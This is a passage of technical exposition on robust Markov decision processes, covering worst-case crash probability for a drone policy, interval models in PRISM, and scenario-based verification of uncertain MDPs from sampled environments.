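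Such properties deal directly with the rare disasters that an expected return can hide. To find the highest probability that a policy $\pi$ ever crashes under an sa-rectangular set, the program gives the crash state a value of 1 and all other states an initial value of 0, then repeats

$$u(s)\leftarrow\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')u(s')$$

for every state except the crash. For 1,000 trips over the square, with a crash probability of up to 0.001 each, the answer is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent. The policy therefore fails a requirement that this probability stay below 1 per cent, even though its expected return is at least 98.9 per trip.

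PRISM represents uncertainty as an interval around each transition probability. If the real errors are linked across states, the computed crash probability is still a valid upper limit, but it can be too high, for the same reason that a rectangular extension can understate the robust return. A property can refer only to what the model contains, so no formula can require the drone to avoid pedestrians if the model has no states that represent them.

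*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe et al., 2020) verifies temporal-logic properties using sampled environments, assuming that each sampled kernel is known. Schnitzer and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2024. They learn an interval model of each sampled environment from recorded runs, then compute a return that the policy achieves under every kernel in those intervals. A single bound covers both the chance that an interval model is wrong and the chance that a new environment is worse than the sampled ones. The intervals ignore coupling between states, but they only have to cover the estimation error for each environment. The sample still captures the differences between environments, such as strong and weak wind, with each wind affecting all states together.
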